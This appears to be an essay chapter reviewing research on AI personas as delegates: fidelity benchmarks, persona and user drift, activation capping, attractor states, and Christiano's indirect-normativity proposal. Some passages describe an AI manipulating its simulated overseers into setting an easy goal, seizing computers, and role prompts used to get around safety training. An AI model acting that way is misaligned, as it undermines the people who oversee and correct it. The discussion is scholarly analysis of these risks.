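A model that misses individuals may still get groups right, and for some research that is enough. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets with participants from more than 130 countries. The model reads a question and a description of a group, then predicts what share of the group chose each option. The score depends on the total variation distance (TVD), which is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to turn the prediction into the real result:

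score = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, prediction) / TVD(people, equal split))

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.80 out of 100 on the benchmark. A score of 40 means roughly that a model's error is 40% smaller than that of an equal split between the answers. For example, if 70% of people say yes, an equal split between yes and no is off by 20 percentage points, and a model that predicts 58% yes is off by 12, so it scores 40. (The benchmark averages the equal split's error over each dataset.) Ten models scored below zero, so an equal split would have been a better prediction. All these models are old by now, and larger models generally scored higher, so newer ones may well do better.

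More reasoning before answering did not meaningfully improve scores. Claude's score fell slightly, to 39.46, when it could reason at length, while more reasoning effort raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.77 to 28.99. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to reproduce answers that people often give by rule of thumb.

The benchmark also bears on Kang's preference for pretrained-only models. Post-training raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but lowered them on the questions that divide people most. Kang's advice therefore looks best for the most divisive questions, where knowing the typical answer helps a delegate least.

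### Talking like someone and judging like them

A persona can be convincing in conversation without matching the person's judgement. Wellyanto and colleagues also had their chatbot compete with the lead author's friends at imitating him. Judges took the chatbot for the lead author in 7 of 10 rounds, but that could easily be luck, given so few rounds and only one person to imitate.

Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, *TwinVoice*, in which models saw earlier messages from a person or a character in a novel and had to pick that individual's actual reply from four options. On a subset that human judges also tried, GPT-5 picked the right reply 60.0% of the time, and the judges' majority vote was right 66.0% of the time. Models were better at matching word choice and opinions than at matching tone and remembering facts about the person.

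In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested conversation and judgement separately, using recorded video calls between strangers who had rated afterwards how much they liked each other. For 355 pairs, the researchers built a persona of each person from that person's *other* calls and let the two personas talk. A language model then read the simulated call and estimated how much the pair would like each other. Its estimates correlated 0.277 with the real ratings, compared with 0.321 when it read the real call, so the simulated calls preserved most of the information the model could use to estimate liking.

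The personas were much worse at identifying which of the two people had liked the other more. They were right in 53–54% of pairs, hardly better than a coin toss. They also rated their partners lower than their owners did, at about 4.4 out of 7 compared with 6.0. Giving a persona its owner's average past rating closed most of this gap, but the persona then largely repeated that number. When Ye and colleagues supplied a stranger's average instead, the correlation with the owner's real ratings fell to almost zero.

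Training the personas to sound more like their owners did not help either. In a second, exploratory round, it made the predictions worse, partly because many of the retrained personas kept repeating whole sentences. Someone who sends a persona on first dates may therefore get a fairly realistic conversation but an inaccurate judgment of how it went.

### Systematic and random error

Random error varies from run to run, so averaging several answers reduces it. Ye and colleagues ran each simulated call four times, and the ratings from single runs agreed only moderately with each other (0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement). Averaging does not reduce systematic error, which shifts answers in the same direction each time.

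Peng and colleagues list five distortions in their personas, all of them systematic: insufficient individuation, stereotyping, representation bias, ideological bias and hyper-rationality.

*Insufficient individuation* means that the personas' answers vary too little. They varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were closer on average to the answers of a persona given no information about the person (0.175 away) than to the person's own (0.252 away). *Stereotyping* means answering as a member of a group. Personas given all 500 answers were only 0.132 away from personas given demographics alone. For a principal with unusual views, both errors move the delegate's answers towards what most people, or most people of that kind, would say.

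*Representation bias* means that some groups get better personas than others. Peng and colleagues' personas were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. The bias may be fixable, at least on survey questions. In Park and colleagues' latest results, accuracy with the interview and survey still differed by 5.2 points between political groups, but so did people's consistency with themselves.

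*Ideological bias* concerns the content of the answers. The personas of Peng and colleagues expressed more trust in other people than their owners did, and more acceptance of hiring algorithms. Park and colleagues found almost no overall lean to the left or right, but too much ideological consistency. The average correlation between an attitude and general ideology was 0.26 among real participants and 0.57 among demographic personas. Using the interview and survey reduced it only to 0.38. If a conservative wants stricter gun laws, a persona given their ideology but not this exception will tend to get their view on gun laws wrong every time it is asked.

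*Hyper-rationality* includes knowing too much. One question in Twin-2K-500 asks for the number of African countries, to test whether seeing an irrelevant number first pulls people's guesses towards it. Zhang and Ma report that personas run on the model Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases. Personas also choose too sensibly in a scenario about a vaccine that carries a small risk of its own. About 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, but the refusal rate for five models ranged from 0.2% to 9.4%.

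Some of the simulations' apparently human irrationality may come from the psychology literature. Peng and colleagues' personas showed a strong tendency to stick with whichever option was already selected in a classic experiment on defaults, but none in a new experiment on the same tendency. More information about the person doesn't seem to reduce hyper-rationality. The interview and survey reduced seven of the eight distortions that Park and colleagues measured by about half, but left hyper-rationality unchanged.

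An error can also be random across a population but systematic for one person. In the "wrong people" row of the table, the errors are +3, +1, −1, −3 and 0, so they cancel out over the five tenants, but Ana's own error remains. If her record never mentions that she owns a flat she rents out, her persona may answer 6 on every run, and the average of a hundred runs would still be 6.

### User drift

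A persona can also turn into a different person because of what someone says to it. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) call this "user drift" in *The Illusion of Intervention*. In their example, a researcher compares two health-coaching chatbots by having each talk to a simulated user described only as a 30-year-old man. One chatbot discusses exercise in technical terms and the other in general terms. To keep each conversation plausible, the model simulating the user may reply to the first chatbot as a serious athlete and to the second as someone less active. If the less active man reports being happier with his coach, the coach may be better, or the man may be easier to please.

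Kang's formula shows how this happens, because the weight of each possible writer, p(z | c), depends on the text so far, including the chatbot's words. Lin and colleagues describe the problem similarly. Let *L* be the traits in the prompt, *X* all of the person's traits and *A* the conversation that person has. A real experiment assigns people to conversations at random, so both groups have the same distribution of traits, P(X | L). In the simulation, that distribution becomes P(X | A, L), so the unstated traits depend on the conversation.

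Lin and colleagues tested for user drift by asking personas about things that a conversation can't change, such as race and citizenship. Most of their tests used 100 personas, specified only by age and sex, and ran each one 30 times. Some personas read one of two leading statements before a political survey question. Others discussed a book or film with a chatbot that praised or criticised it. For most models, the answers about fixed traits and background differed noticeably between the two versions of each test, although two of the older, smaller models showed little difference in the film test.

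Whether specifying more traits reduces the drift depends on which traits are added. In the survey test, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for several models. Adding religion and answers to questions closely related to the topic usually reduced it.

Despite its name, user drift is a fidelity error, not deliberative drift. A real person doesn't change race or gain years of athletic training because of how a chatbot talks to them. In the notation above, s(q,t) has changed for a reason unrelated to h(q,t).

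The wording of a message can affect how a delegate responds when the principal's record lacks relevant information. Suppose a tenant's record doesn't mention how much they know about leases. If the landlord's first message is full of legal terms, the persona may reply as an experienced renter who is willing to waive a standard protection. If the message is chatty, it may reply as a nervous first-time renter and ask for that protection in writing. The same tenant could end up with different lease terms depending on how the landlord writes.

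## What happens to the imitation when the persona thinks or talks for longer?

A persona answers a survey question in seconds, but a delegate considering a social media ban may write out a long chain of reasoning first, and the imitation can change during that reasoning. This change is the persona's extra movement, the part of the fidelity error that tests on quick answers can't detect.

The imitation can get worse in two ways as the persona thinks or talks for longer. Reasoning can pull the answer towards what is correct, or best by some standard, and away from what the person would have said. The persona can also fade as the text grows, because the description of the person becomes a smaller part of what the model is continuing. These problems need different remedies, since reminding the model of the description can help with fading but doesn't stop it from reasoning its way to a better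 answer than the person would give.

### Reasoning towards the right answer

Trainee teachers sometimes practise on simulated pupils. Suppose a pupil works out 82 − 25 as 63 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column. Explaining how to borrow from the tens might correct the mistake, but saying only "that's not correct, try again" probably won't, because the pupil still doesn't know what went wrong.

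Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether language models can play such a pupil. They gave each model a maths problem and the pupil's wrong answer, followed by one of three kinds of feedback. Targeted feedback addressed the pupil's actual misconception, misaligned feedback addressed a different one, and generic feedback said only that the answer was wrong. They then calculated a "selective flip score":

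score = F(targeted) − ½ [F(misaligned) + F(generic)]

Each F is the share of cases in which the simulated pupil switched to the correct answer. A pupil who learned only from relevant feedback would score 1, and one who switched no matter what the teacher said would score 0.

The seven models scored between 0.00 and 0.14. On arithmetic problems, the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, switched to the right answer 96% of the time after targeted feedback, 94% after misaligned feedback and 93% after generic feedback. Apparently, any criticism prompted it to solve the problem itself. Weaker models scored slightly higher, partly because they couldn't always find the right answer without help.

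In another version, the model first had to explain the wrong answer as the pupil would. Several of the stronger models did this coherently, then abandoned the explanation as soon as they received the feedback. A persona can therefore convincingly explain a belief that has almost no influence on its next answer.

The test is a limited measure of imitation, partly because the models saw the wrong answer but had to guess the misconception behind it. They were also scored against a rule about how pupils should respond, not against recorded pupils, some of whom might also work out the answer after a bare "try again". The feedback caused the switching, not the length of the reasoning. A version of Qwen3-80B that reasons before it answers scored 0.01, the same as the ordinary version.

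*Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) describes the general problem as a mismatch between a "solver", which looks for the best move, and a "sampler", which reproduces the range of things people do, including late concessions and mediocre deals. Andric had five agents negotiate over a regulation, such as limits on banks' trading, for up to fifteen turns. On each turn one agent supported, opposed, conceded, made a counter-proposal or left. An authority would decide any issues still open at the end.

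Without a structured notebook, the agents almost never agreed, and 314 of 315 negotiations went to the authority. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning did not help, as none of 135 runs ended in agreement. With reasoning on, GPT-5.2 made a counter-proposal on every turn of every run. DeepSeek V3.2 looked much more lifelike in a scenario about electricity shortages. Its agents made concessions in 14 of the 15 runs, and every run took a different course. Anyone who judged the simulation by how varied and flexible the talks seemed would have approved it, even though no run produced a deal.

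The agents could reach agreement under these rules, and did in 141 of 180 runs when each kept a short notebook of concessions and open issues. Giving them similar notes ready-made didn't help, nor did letting them think privately in any form they liked. With the notebook, some models compromised nearly every time, which is unrealistic because negotiated rulemaking, the American practice that the scenarios imitate, reaches full consensus in roughly a third of cases.

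Holding out was not the only reasonable strategy, even though the agents lost nothing by leaving the decision to the authority. Andric shows this with simple scripted negotiators, one of which conceded more as the deadline approached and reached agreement in 14 of 15 runs. But no people played the game, so we don't know how often they would have agreed. The experiment also doesn't show that reasoning makes imitation worse, because agreement was already so rare without reasoning that it could hardly fall further.

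Where researchers have human data to compare with, reasoning mostly makes little difference. In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of past behaviour by users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou and had them predict what each user would do next, such as like a video or complain to customer service. Qwen3-8B scored 30.82 without its thinking mode and 30.77 with it. For three smaller models, thinking changed the score by between −0.25 and +1.24 points. These results fit the near-null result for reasoning on SimBench. The models' reasoning tended to be generic justifications and guesses, with little about the particular user.

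The 8B model improved much more when Chen and colleagues trained it to reason about the user in a fixed order: their profile, their recent interests and tiredness, how well the item suited them, and whether they were likely to be deciding carefully or on impulse. Its score rose to 41.40, compared with 34.34 after training on free-form reasoning and 31.62 after training on the answers alone. What the model reasoned about seems to have mattered more than whether it reasoned. (Another model wrote the training examples, sometimes after seeing the real answer, so they are not a record of how users think.)

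Reasoning can also correct a model's average answer while leaving too little variation among its answers. In *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025) repeated nine experiments on business decisions using older models with no reasoning mode switched on. Adding "Explain your reasoning process first" to the prompt moved the answers closer to people's in some experiments and further away in others. It mainly changed the average, but in many of the experiments the lack of variation was the larger problem.

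In one experiment, the player runs a shop for 25 days and decides each morning how many widgets to stock. People order more when they pay for the stock themselves than when customers finance it. With reasoning, one model's average order rose from 9.2 to 10.0 widgets when it paid and from 7.9 to 9.5 when customers did, which brought both closer to the human figures. The difference between the two conditions, the bias the experiment was designed to detect, shrank from about 1.3 widgets to 0.5.

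Zhang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning in all nine experiments. The runs that matched human behaviour worst tended to be those in which a model cited uncertainty as a reason to repeat the same decision. People in these experiments change their orders after a bad day, even when they would do better to keep them the same. A delegate that reasons its way to a steady policy may make better decisions than its principal, but it isn't imitating that person.

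The evidence that reasoning rarely helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Reasoning mode did harm in Shao's card puzzle, where it made simulated groups that were already too unanimous even more so. But Andric cites a 2026 study by Guiomar and colleagues that found reasoning brought a model closer to human cognition in one single-agent setting.

Nearly all of this research compares the model with ordinary decisions that people made in minutes. A principal may instead want to know what they would conclude after thinking for a month. Reasoning that makes a persona worse at predicting the principal's answer today might make it better at predicting their answer after that month, or it might just replace the principal's reasons with the model's.

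### When the persona fades

In *persona drift*, a model moves away from its persona as a conversation or chain of reasoning gets longer. One proposed explanation is that the model gives less weight to its opening instructions as more text follows them. Kang's formula suggests another explanation. Everything the persona writes becomes part of the context *c*, so a remark that is slightly out of character makes it more probable that the next remark will come from a slightly different writer.

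Much of the research concerns the one persona that every chatbot has, the helpful Assistant. In *The Assistant Axis* (January 2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues looked for this persona inside three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers had each model answer the same questions in 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They also averaged the activations for the model's ordinary answers.

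In all three models, the roles differed mainly along a scale from characters such as bards and ghosts to consultants and reviewers. The ordinary Assistant was close to the consultants and reviewers. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the Assistant's average activations minus the average for the other roles. The position of a new response along this axis shows how far the model is from its default character at that moment.

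Other models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects, to test what moves the target models away from the Assistant. The target models stayed near the Assistant when they helped with coding or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Bounded tasks and practical instructions kept them near it, while emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on itself moved them away.

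Length alone doesn't seem to cause the drift. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next response fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that response had moved from the previous one. If delegates behave similarly, ten turns about what someone wants from life may distort a persona more than a hundred turns about a lease.

The proposed remedy, *activation capping*, sets a minimum position on the axis. Let *h* be a layer's activations, *v* the direction of the Assistant Axis (with length 1) and τ the minimum. Then the model's activations become

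h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along the axis. If it is 3 and the minimum is 5, the bracket is −2, so the formula adds 2 in the direction of the Assistant. If the position is 6, nothing changes. Lu and colleagues applied this to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This reduced harmful responses to prompts that used a role to get around safety training by nearly 60%, and it did not lower the overall results on four tests of ability.

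Capping would probably be the wrong remedy for a delegate, because it pushes the model towards the Assistant, and playing a tenant called Ana requires moving away from it. When the researchers pushed Qwen *away* from the Assistant, it played its roles more fully. Given the role of an economist, it had first answered that Alibaba developed it, but after the push it answered that it was born in São Paulo. To stabilise Ana's delegate, a developer would need a direction that represents Ana. The Assistant direction, which separates roles such as consultant from roles such as ghost, may have little to do with her opinion on rent caps.

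Real work sessions can last much longer than 15 turns. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 sessions in which people had used AI agents, mostly for programming. The one they examined most closely ran to 9,643 agent steps. At several points they copied the session, asked the model an unrelated question in the copy, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the original session. When asked for its favourite programming language, a model might reply in a new chat that it has no preferences, but name Python after the long session.

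They rated such replies from 0 to 3 for how closely they kept to the usual assistant manner. For 17 of 23 models, the rating was at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after meaningless filler text of the same length. Most of the change often came early and persisted, and unrelated sessions caused about as much change. This again suggests content matters more than length. Inserting one short exchange, with a reminder of the assistant's identity and an example reply, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models tested. A placebo exchange also had some effect, so the interruption itself may explain part of the recovery.

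### Reminding the persona who it is

Losing an assigned human persona is more serious, and harder to reverse, than a chatbot admitting that it likes Python, since that chatbot is still a competent programmer. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day in conversations of 28 turns. Every four turns, four language-model judges rated the student's latest remarks on an 18-item symptom scale from 0 to 54.

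Without any intervention, the average fell from 27.5 to 7.6. The researchers tried three remedies, each of which added a message that only the persona's model could see:

| Message to the persona | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Short reminder to follow the persona | 26.6–26.9 | 10.6–10.9 | 22–27% |
| The full persona description again | 26.2–26.3 | 12.9–13.2 | 35–38% |
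| New instructions about the behaviour that had faded | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after the eighth turn, when the messages could begin to have an effect. The ranges cover two schedules. Sending a reminder only when the ratings had dropped worked no better overall than sending it at fixed times. Another model wrote the tailored instructions, based on which symptoms the student was showing too little or too much.

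A fall of almost three quarters in 28 turns is large, though a real student might also show fewer symptoms as a chat went on, and the study has no human conversations to compare with. A questionnaire might miss the fall. Leins and colleagues cite earlier work in which personas kept answering direct questions in character while their unprompted behaviour became less so. A developer who repeated a survey at the end of a long deliberation could therefore approve a persona that had already stopped thinking like the principal.

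The best remedy also has a drawback for a delegate that is supposed to think. The tailored instructions steer the persona back to its own first ratings, which makes sense for a student whose ADHD shouldn't disappear during a conversation. The parent in the earlier example, however, would have moved from 60 to 70 after long thought. A monitor that held the delegate to 60 would remove that change as an error. If the monitor worked perfectly, the delegate would give the same answer after a year of thought as it gave at the start.

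### Where long conversations settle

When a persona fades, other behaviour replaces it. Researchers use the term *attractor state* for a pattern of behaviour that conversations tend to settle into from different starting points. For example, Anthropic reported in 2025 that when two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely to each other, they usually moved from discussing philosophy to thanking each other and then to exchanging symbols.

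Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for attractors in debates on 20 controversial subjects. Two agents debated a proposal for 20 turns, one supporting it and the other opposing it. The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers that represent its content and style, subtracted the average for the subject, and compared where the debates ended. When both agents ran on the same model, the debates started close together but ended in a region typical of that model. This also happened when neither agent had a position to defend.

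When the two sides of a debate ran on different models, their endpoints were 23.6% closer together on average than when each model debated itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Claude Haiku tends to comment on the conversation itself, and its partners began to do this more too.

Much of this is style, but Ko and Geiping also had the agents rate their own support for the proposal from 1 to 5 after each turn. Without assigned sides, the models settled at different levels, with Grok 4.1 more supportive and Claude Haiku below the midpoint. When agents were assigned sides and paired with a different model, Gemini, GPT and Qwen agents tended to drift towards neutral, and some GPT agents assigned to oppose a proposal came to support it. Grok held its position throughout, and its ratings stayed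 apart from its opponents' even as its replies became more like theirs in style.

The choice of model could therefore affect the outcome when delegates deliberate. If one tenant's delegate runs on a model that gives way easily and another's runs on a model that doesn't, the second tenant may get more of what they want for reasons unrelated to either tenant's views. A delegate that thinks by arguing with a copy of itself avoids the other model's influence, but its conclusion may still depend more on its own model than on the principal. Running the argument many times would not remove that bias, because it is systematic.

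### Does the error keep growing?

Engineers met a version of this problem in *imitation learning*, where a program learns a task by copying an expert. Suppose a program learns to steer from recordings of a careful driver. It makes few mistakes in situations like those in the recordings. But the driver never drifted onto the grass verge, so if the program does, it has no examples to follow.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) gives the standard bound, which it credits to Ross and Bagnell. Let ε be the probability of a mistake at each step *in situations the expert encounters*, and let T be the number of steps. Then the expected number of mistakes can be as high as

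ε T²

At each of the T steps, the program has a chance of at most about ε of making its first mistake. In the worst case, every later step is wrong too, so a first mistake can lead to as many as T mistakes in total. Summing over the T steps bounds the expected number of mistakes at about εT². With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10 mistakes. If one mistake never led to another, the expected number would be εT, or 0.1.

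The expert can bring the total back down to about εT by helping during training. The program drives, the expert shows what they would have done wherever it ends up, and the program trains again on the new examples, so it learns how to get back onto the road from the verge. The guarantee is linear, or nearly linear, in both ε and T, but it requires an expert who can respond to the situations the program creates.

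A persona that has reasoned for a long time may be in the same position as the car on the verge. By step 60 it could be weighing an argument that the tenant would never have raised, and nothing in the tenant's record shows how they would respond to it. The tenant could answer if someone asked them at that point. Without such questions, only the quadratic bound applies. That bound is a worst case, and a persona that slips out of character in one sentence may well recover in the next.

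The bound counts mistakes, but for a view on a scale we also want to know how far the answer is off. A simple recursion can describe this. Let x(t) be the error after step *t*, *a* the share of the existing error that carries over to the next step, and *b* the new error that each step adds:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) + b

If *a* is between 0 and 1, the error settles at b/(1 − a), because at that level each step removes exactly as much as it adds. If *a* is 1, it grows by *b* every time. This was the case in the earlier example of 100 steps that each pushed the answer 0.2 points too far. If *a* is greater than 1, the error feeds on itself. Starting from zero, with b = 1:

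| Steps | a = 0.8 | a = 1 | a = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 20 | 33.1 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 50 | 209.3 |

Keeping the persona description in context might keep *a* below 1, because the model can draw on it at each step. But *a* might be above 1 if the model treats the persona's last remark as evidence of who the persona is.

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that drift can level off. In one task, models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone, while the user kept asking for something chattier. In the other, models played customers with a fixed goal, such as exchanging a keyboard. At each turn, the researchers measured how far the model's next-word probabilities were from those of GPT-4.1, which saw the same conversation and the original goal. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0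 when two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit.

The gap fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the customer task, reminding the models of the goal reduced the average gap by 6–12%. With reminders, the estimated level at which the gap would settle fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the 70B version.

They attribute the levelling off to a force that pulls the model back when it has strayed, but their estimates don't establish that. In the recursion above, the estimates without reminders correspond to values of *a* between −0.43 and 0.04, so the gap at one turn hardly predicts the gap at the next. Random variation around a fixed level would look much the same. The results do count against rapid growth, at least over the eight turns of the rewriting task.

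They also don't show that the models stayed close to a person, because the comparison was with GPT-4.1. A model could keep a constant distance from GPT-4.1 while both moved away from the customer they were imitating. An error can also level off at a high value. The ADHD ratings in the study by Leins and colleagues were still falling at turn 28, but they can't fall below 0. A persona that stayed at 0 would be stable but show no visible sign of the student's ADHD.

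The longest tests provide the least evidence about values. Ding and colleagues followed sessions over hours and thousands of steps, but they measured an assistant's manner. Ko and Geiping measured opinions over 20 turns, but for assigned roles rather than real people. The other experiments on long conversations measured symptoms, formatting and the pursuit of a customer's goal. None of these experiments followed both a real person and a persona of that person while each thought for the same length of time.

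Short tests can't easily fill this gap, because slow growth and slow levelling off look alike at first. With *b* = 1, the error after 8 steps is 7.5 if *a* is 0.98 and 8.6 if it is 1.02. Ordinary noise could hide that difference. After 200 steps, the errors are about 49 and 2,600.

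## Would a perfect copy's values change too?

Suppose the imitation is perfect, so that only deliberative drift remains. If the parent would move from 60 to 70 on the social media ban after long thought, so would the parent's upload. A 10-point change on one policy may not matter much, but some proposals would let a copy think for centuries about what is worth wanting and then use its conclusions as the goal of a powerful AI.

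### Christiano's 2012 proposal

Paul Christiano put forward the most detailed plan of this kind in 2012 and introduced it to the LessWrong forum in a short post, *formalizing value extrapolation*. It is a version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls *indirect normativity*, which means giving an AI a way to work out what is valuable instead of a list of valuable things. The plan has five steps:

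1. Collect detailed data on one person, such as brain scans, and define *H* as the simplest mathematical model that fits the data.
2. Define *T*, an ideal computer with unlimited time and memory. A version of the programming language Python with no memory limit would do.
3. Define what would happen if H could use T. H would probably begin by programming pleasant surroundings and some company, such as copies of H or simulations of other people. They could then think for as long as they liked about what should happen in the real world.
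4. Let their work end in a number, *U*, which scores what the real AI does.
5. Build the real AI to make U as high as possible.

The plan doesn't require anyone to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog post critical of the plan, compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is exactly defined even though nobody could count the primes one by one. The AI would likewise have to reason about U without calculating it, and choose the action with the highest expected score given its uncertainty. For example, it might conclude that people who thought for centuries would still object to torture, and so avoid torture from the start.

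One commenter on the forum doubted that the AI could get even that far. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain data, a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the data. It would still identify the same person and the same U, but the AI could learn nothing about torture from it. Someone replied that the AI could rely on the understanding people already have of each other, or ask them. The commenter wasn't satisfied, because nobody knows how to define "torture" formally enough to answer such a question.

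The plan intends deliberative drift. H is supposed to spend centuries noticing mistakes, learning, and arriving at better views than anyone has now, which would be unnecessary if Christiano had wanted the AI to pursue H's present values. Christiano also argued on practical grounds that, with a catastrophe possibly approaching, people should concentrate on avoiding it and leave the philosophy to someone with more time.

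Christiano did not recommend building the system, and *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) says that it is not an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The paper claims only that this was the first precisely specified goal, to Christiano's knowledge, that would not *obviously* have terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. That precision let many critics say exactly where the goal would go wrong.

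### What could go wrong inside the simulation

*extrapolating values without outsourcing*, another 2012 post, objects that the plan leaves all the details of working out human values to the simulated people. It proposes that researchers instead identify how humans make decisions, idealise that procedure by its own standards, and give the result to the AI. *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* objects that the AI would apparently need superhuman abilities before it had solved its philosophical problems. It might then seize most of the world's computers to work out U before it had learned that people would mind.

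Another objection concerns what confinement would do to the person in the simulation. One commenter imagined spending a lifetime in a box to answer a single moral question, such as whether to cure someone of cancer. After ten years the prisoner might be mentally ill or might give the wrong answer out of spite, and a perfect copy would do the same. Christiano replied that the simulated person would not be a prisoner, because they could create a comfortable place to live and a community.

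But creating that world creates new risks. H's early choices about it could affect every later choice, so a small difference on the first day might lead to a very different conclusion. Unlimited computing power could also tempt H, who might start by programming an attractive companion and end up with a life so enjoyable that H never returns to the question. Another commenter thought the job was too hard for any one person, since H would have to set up a productive society of uploads while keeping everyone's values, including H's own, from drifting.

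H's situation would also be very unlike any real person's. Christiano pointed out that anyone who had an apparently infinite computer would soon realise that they were hypothetical, which could change their views on whether people in hypothetical situations matter. No real person has a comparable reason to change their mind, so H's conclusion might depend on H being hypothetical, which the people H is supposed to help are not.

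This makes another objection more serious. If H's values are partly selfish, or if long reflection leads H to conclude that selfishness is right, H might direct the AI to benefit the simulated people instead of the biological ones. This could happen without any change in H's values. In the thought "I want to live a long and happy life," "I" refers to whoever is thinking it, so the copy's wish is about the copy. The distinction between fidelity error and drift doesn't capture this difference, because the principal and the copy would answer every question in the same words.

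#### Could the AI influence its own instructions?

The outer AI aims for a high score, and H's community decides how to score it. A commenter therefore worried that the AI might get the community to choose a goal that is easy to satisfy, even without sending any messages. If the community simulated the AI to see how it would respond to various goals, the AI could anticipate this and behave in whatever way would lead them to choose an easy one.

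Another participant replied that the AI can't influence people who don't listen to it. The simulation should take no outside input, and the people in it should not run a copy of the AI, just as they should not run any other dangerous program. The commenter called this a good point but expected the people inside to relax the rule eventually, because once they knew enough, they might find it useful to reason about how the AI would respond to each goal.

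Christiano wanted to leave the simulated people the option of watching the AI's reasoning, so that they could reward it in detail, for instance for replacing itself with a safer kind of AI. A sealed simulation therefore protects H from manipulation but makes it harder for H to give good instructions. In an open simulation, the AI is one of the conditions that determine h(q,t), so a perfect copy would respond to manipulation just as the principal would.

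### Which reflection should count?

Even if nobody manipulates H, someone has to choose the conditions for H's reflection. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* lists some of these choices, including which person to copy, at what age, in what surroundings and for how long. It gives hunger as an example. Hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, so perhaps the copy should never be hungry. But people's sympathy for others may depend on knowing what suffering is like. A copy that has not felt hunger for three hundred years might care less about people who have, which would make this seemingly technical choice a moral one.

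The philosopher Joe Carlsmith developed this problem in 2021 as an objection to the view that something is valuable for a person if, and because, an idealised version of that person would value it. The idealised person might know all the facts, imagine them vividly and reason without contradictions. The view is attractive because it recognises that people can value things because of mistaken beliefs. For example, someone who cares about a robot puppy's happiness would stop caring if they knew it felt nothing.

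Improving a mind without changing its values would be easy if the values were stored separately. Carlsmith imagines a robot with "maximise paperclips" written into its memory. Engineers could make the robot much cleverer and then check that the line was still there. People instead have a jumble of desires, habits and intuitions that often conflict. The idealisation has to turn this jumble into a consistent set of values, so the choice of procedure helps determine those values. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose a procedure and finds problems with each.

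One option is to look for a procedure that is best whatever the person thinks of it, such as giving them all the information there is. But people might reach different conclusions if they learned the same facts in a different order. It can also be hard to tell whether an experience gives someone insight or brainwashes them. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to them. Should their ideal self read it? The change looks like brainwashing to the altruist now, but would seem like insight once they had read the book. Full information doesn't settle which it is, because the altruist can already predict exactly what the book would do.

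Another option is to use the procedure the person already favours, but many people have no settled preference about how to reflect, and those who do could be wrong. Someone might endorse a method of reasoning until they discover that it would make them give up friendship. They could reasonably count that against the method, but this option doesn't let them, because it treats their present preference about methods as beyond criticism.

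The remaining option is to use whatever procedure the idealised person would favour, which is circular. Requiring only that a person approve of the procedure after going through it is too weak a test. If someone brainwashed the parent into wanting only paperclips, the parent might well be grateful for the brainwashing.

Any limit on the process looks arbitrary too. If the standard is what ten copies would conclude after a thousand years, it could just as well be what a hundred copies would conclude after a billion. With more time, the copy may also become hard to understand. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, whose ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light moving among tiny mirrors. This version insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree after the same upgrade, but it isn't clear that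 this gives him a reason to agree now.

These choices matter little if reasonable procedures converge, meaning that they lead to roughly the same values. Christiano has described the plan as letting reflection run until one can expect it to have converged adequately, which assumes that it would converge. But in the same exchange, Christiano said that people may have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, which would develop differently depending on the path their reflection took. Carlsmith thinks convergence is possible but not guaranteed.

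### Choosing to defer anyway

The copies can still be useful if they don't fully converge. Carlsmith points out that people's idealised selves might disagree about a great deal and still agree that nobody should spend their life eating bricks or torturing cats. Suppose a hundred versions of the parent reflect under different but reasonable conditions, and their support for the ban ranges from 55 to 95. All of them would vote yes, so the parent could let them decide the vote, but they would disagree about how much of $100 to donate to the campaign.

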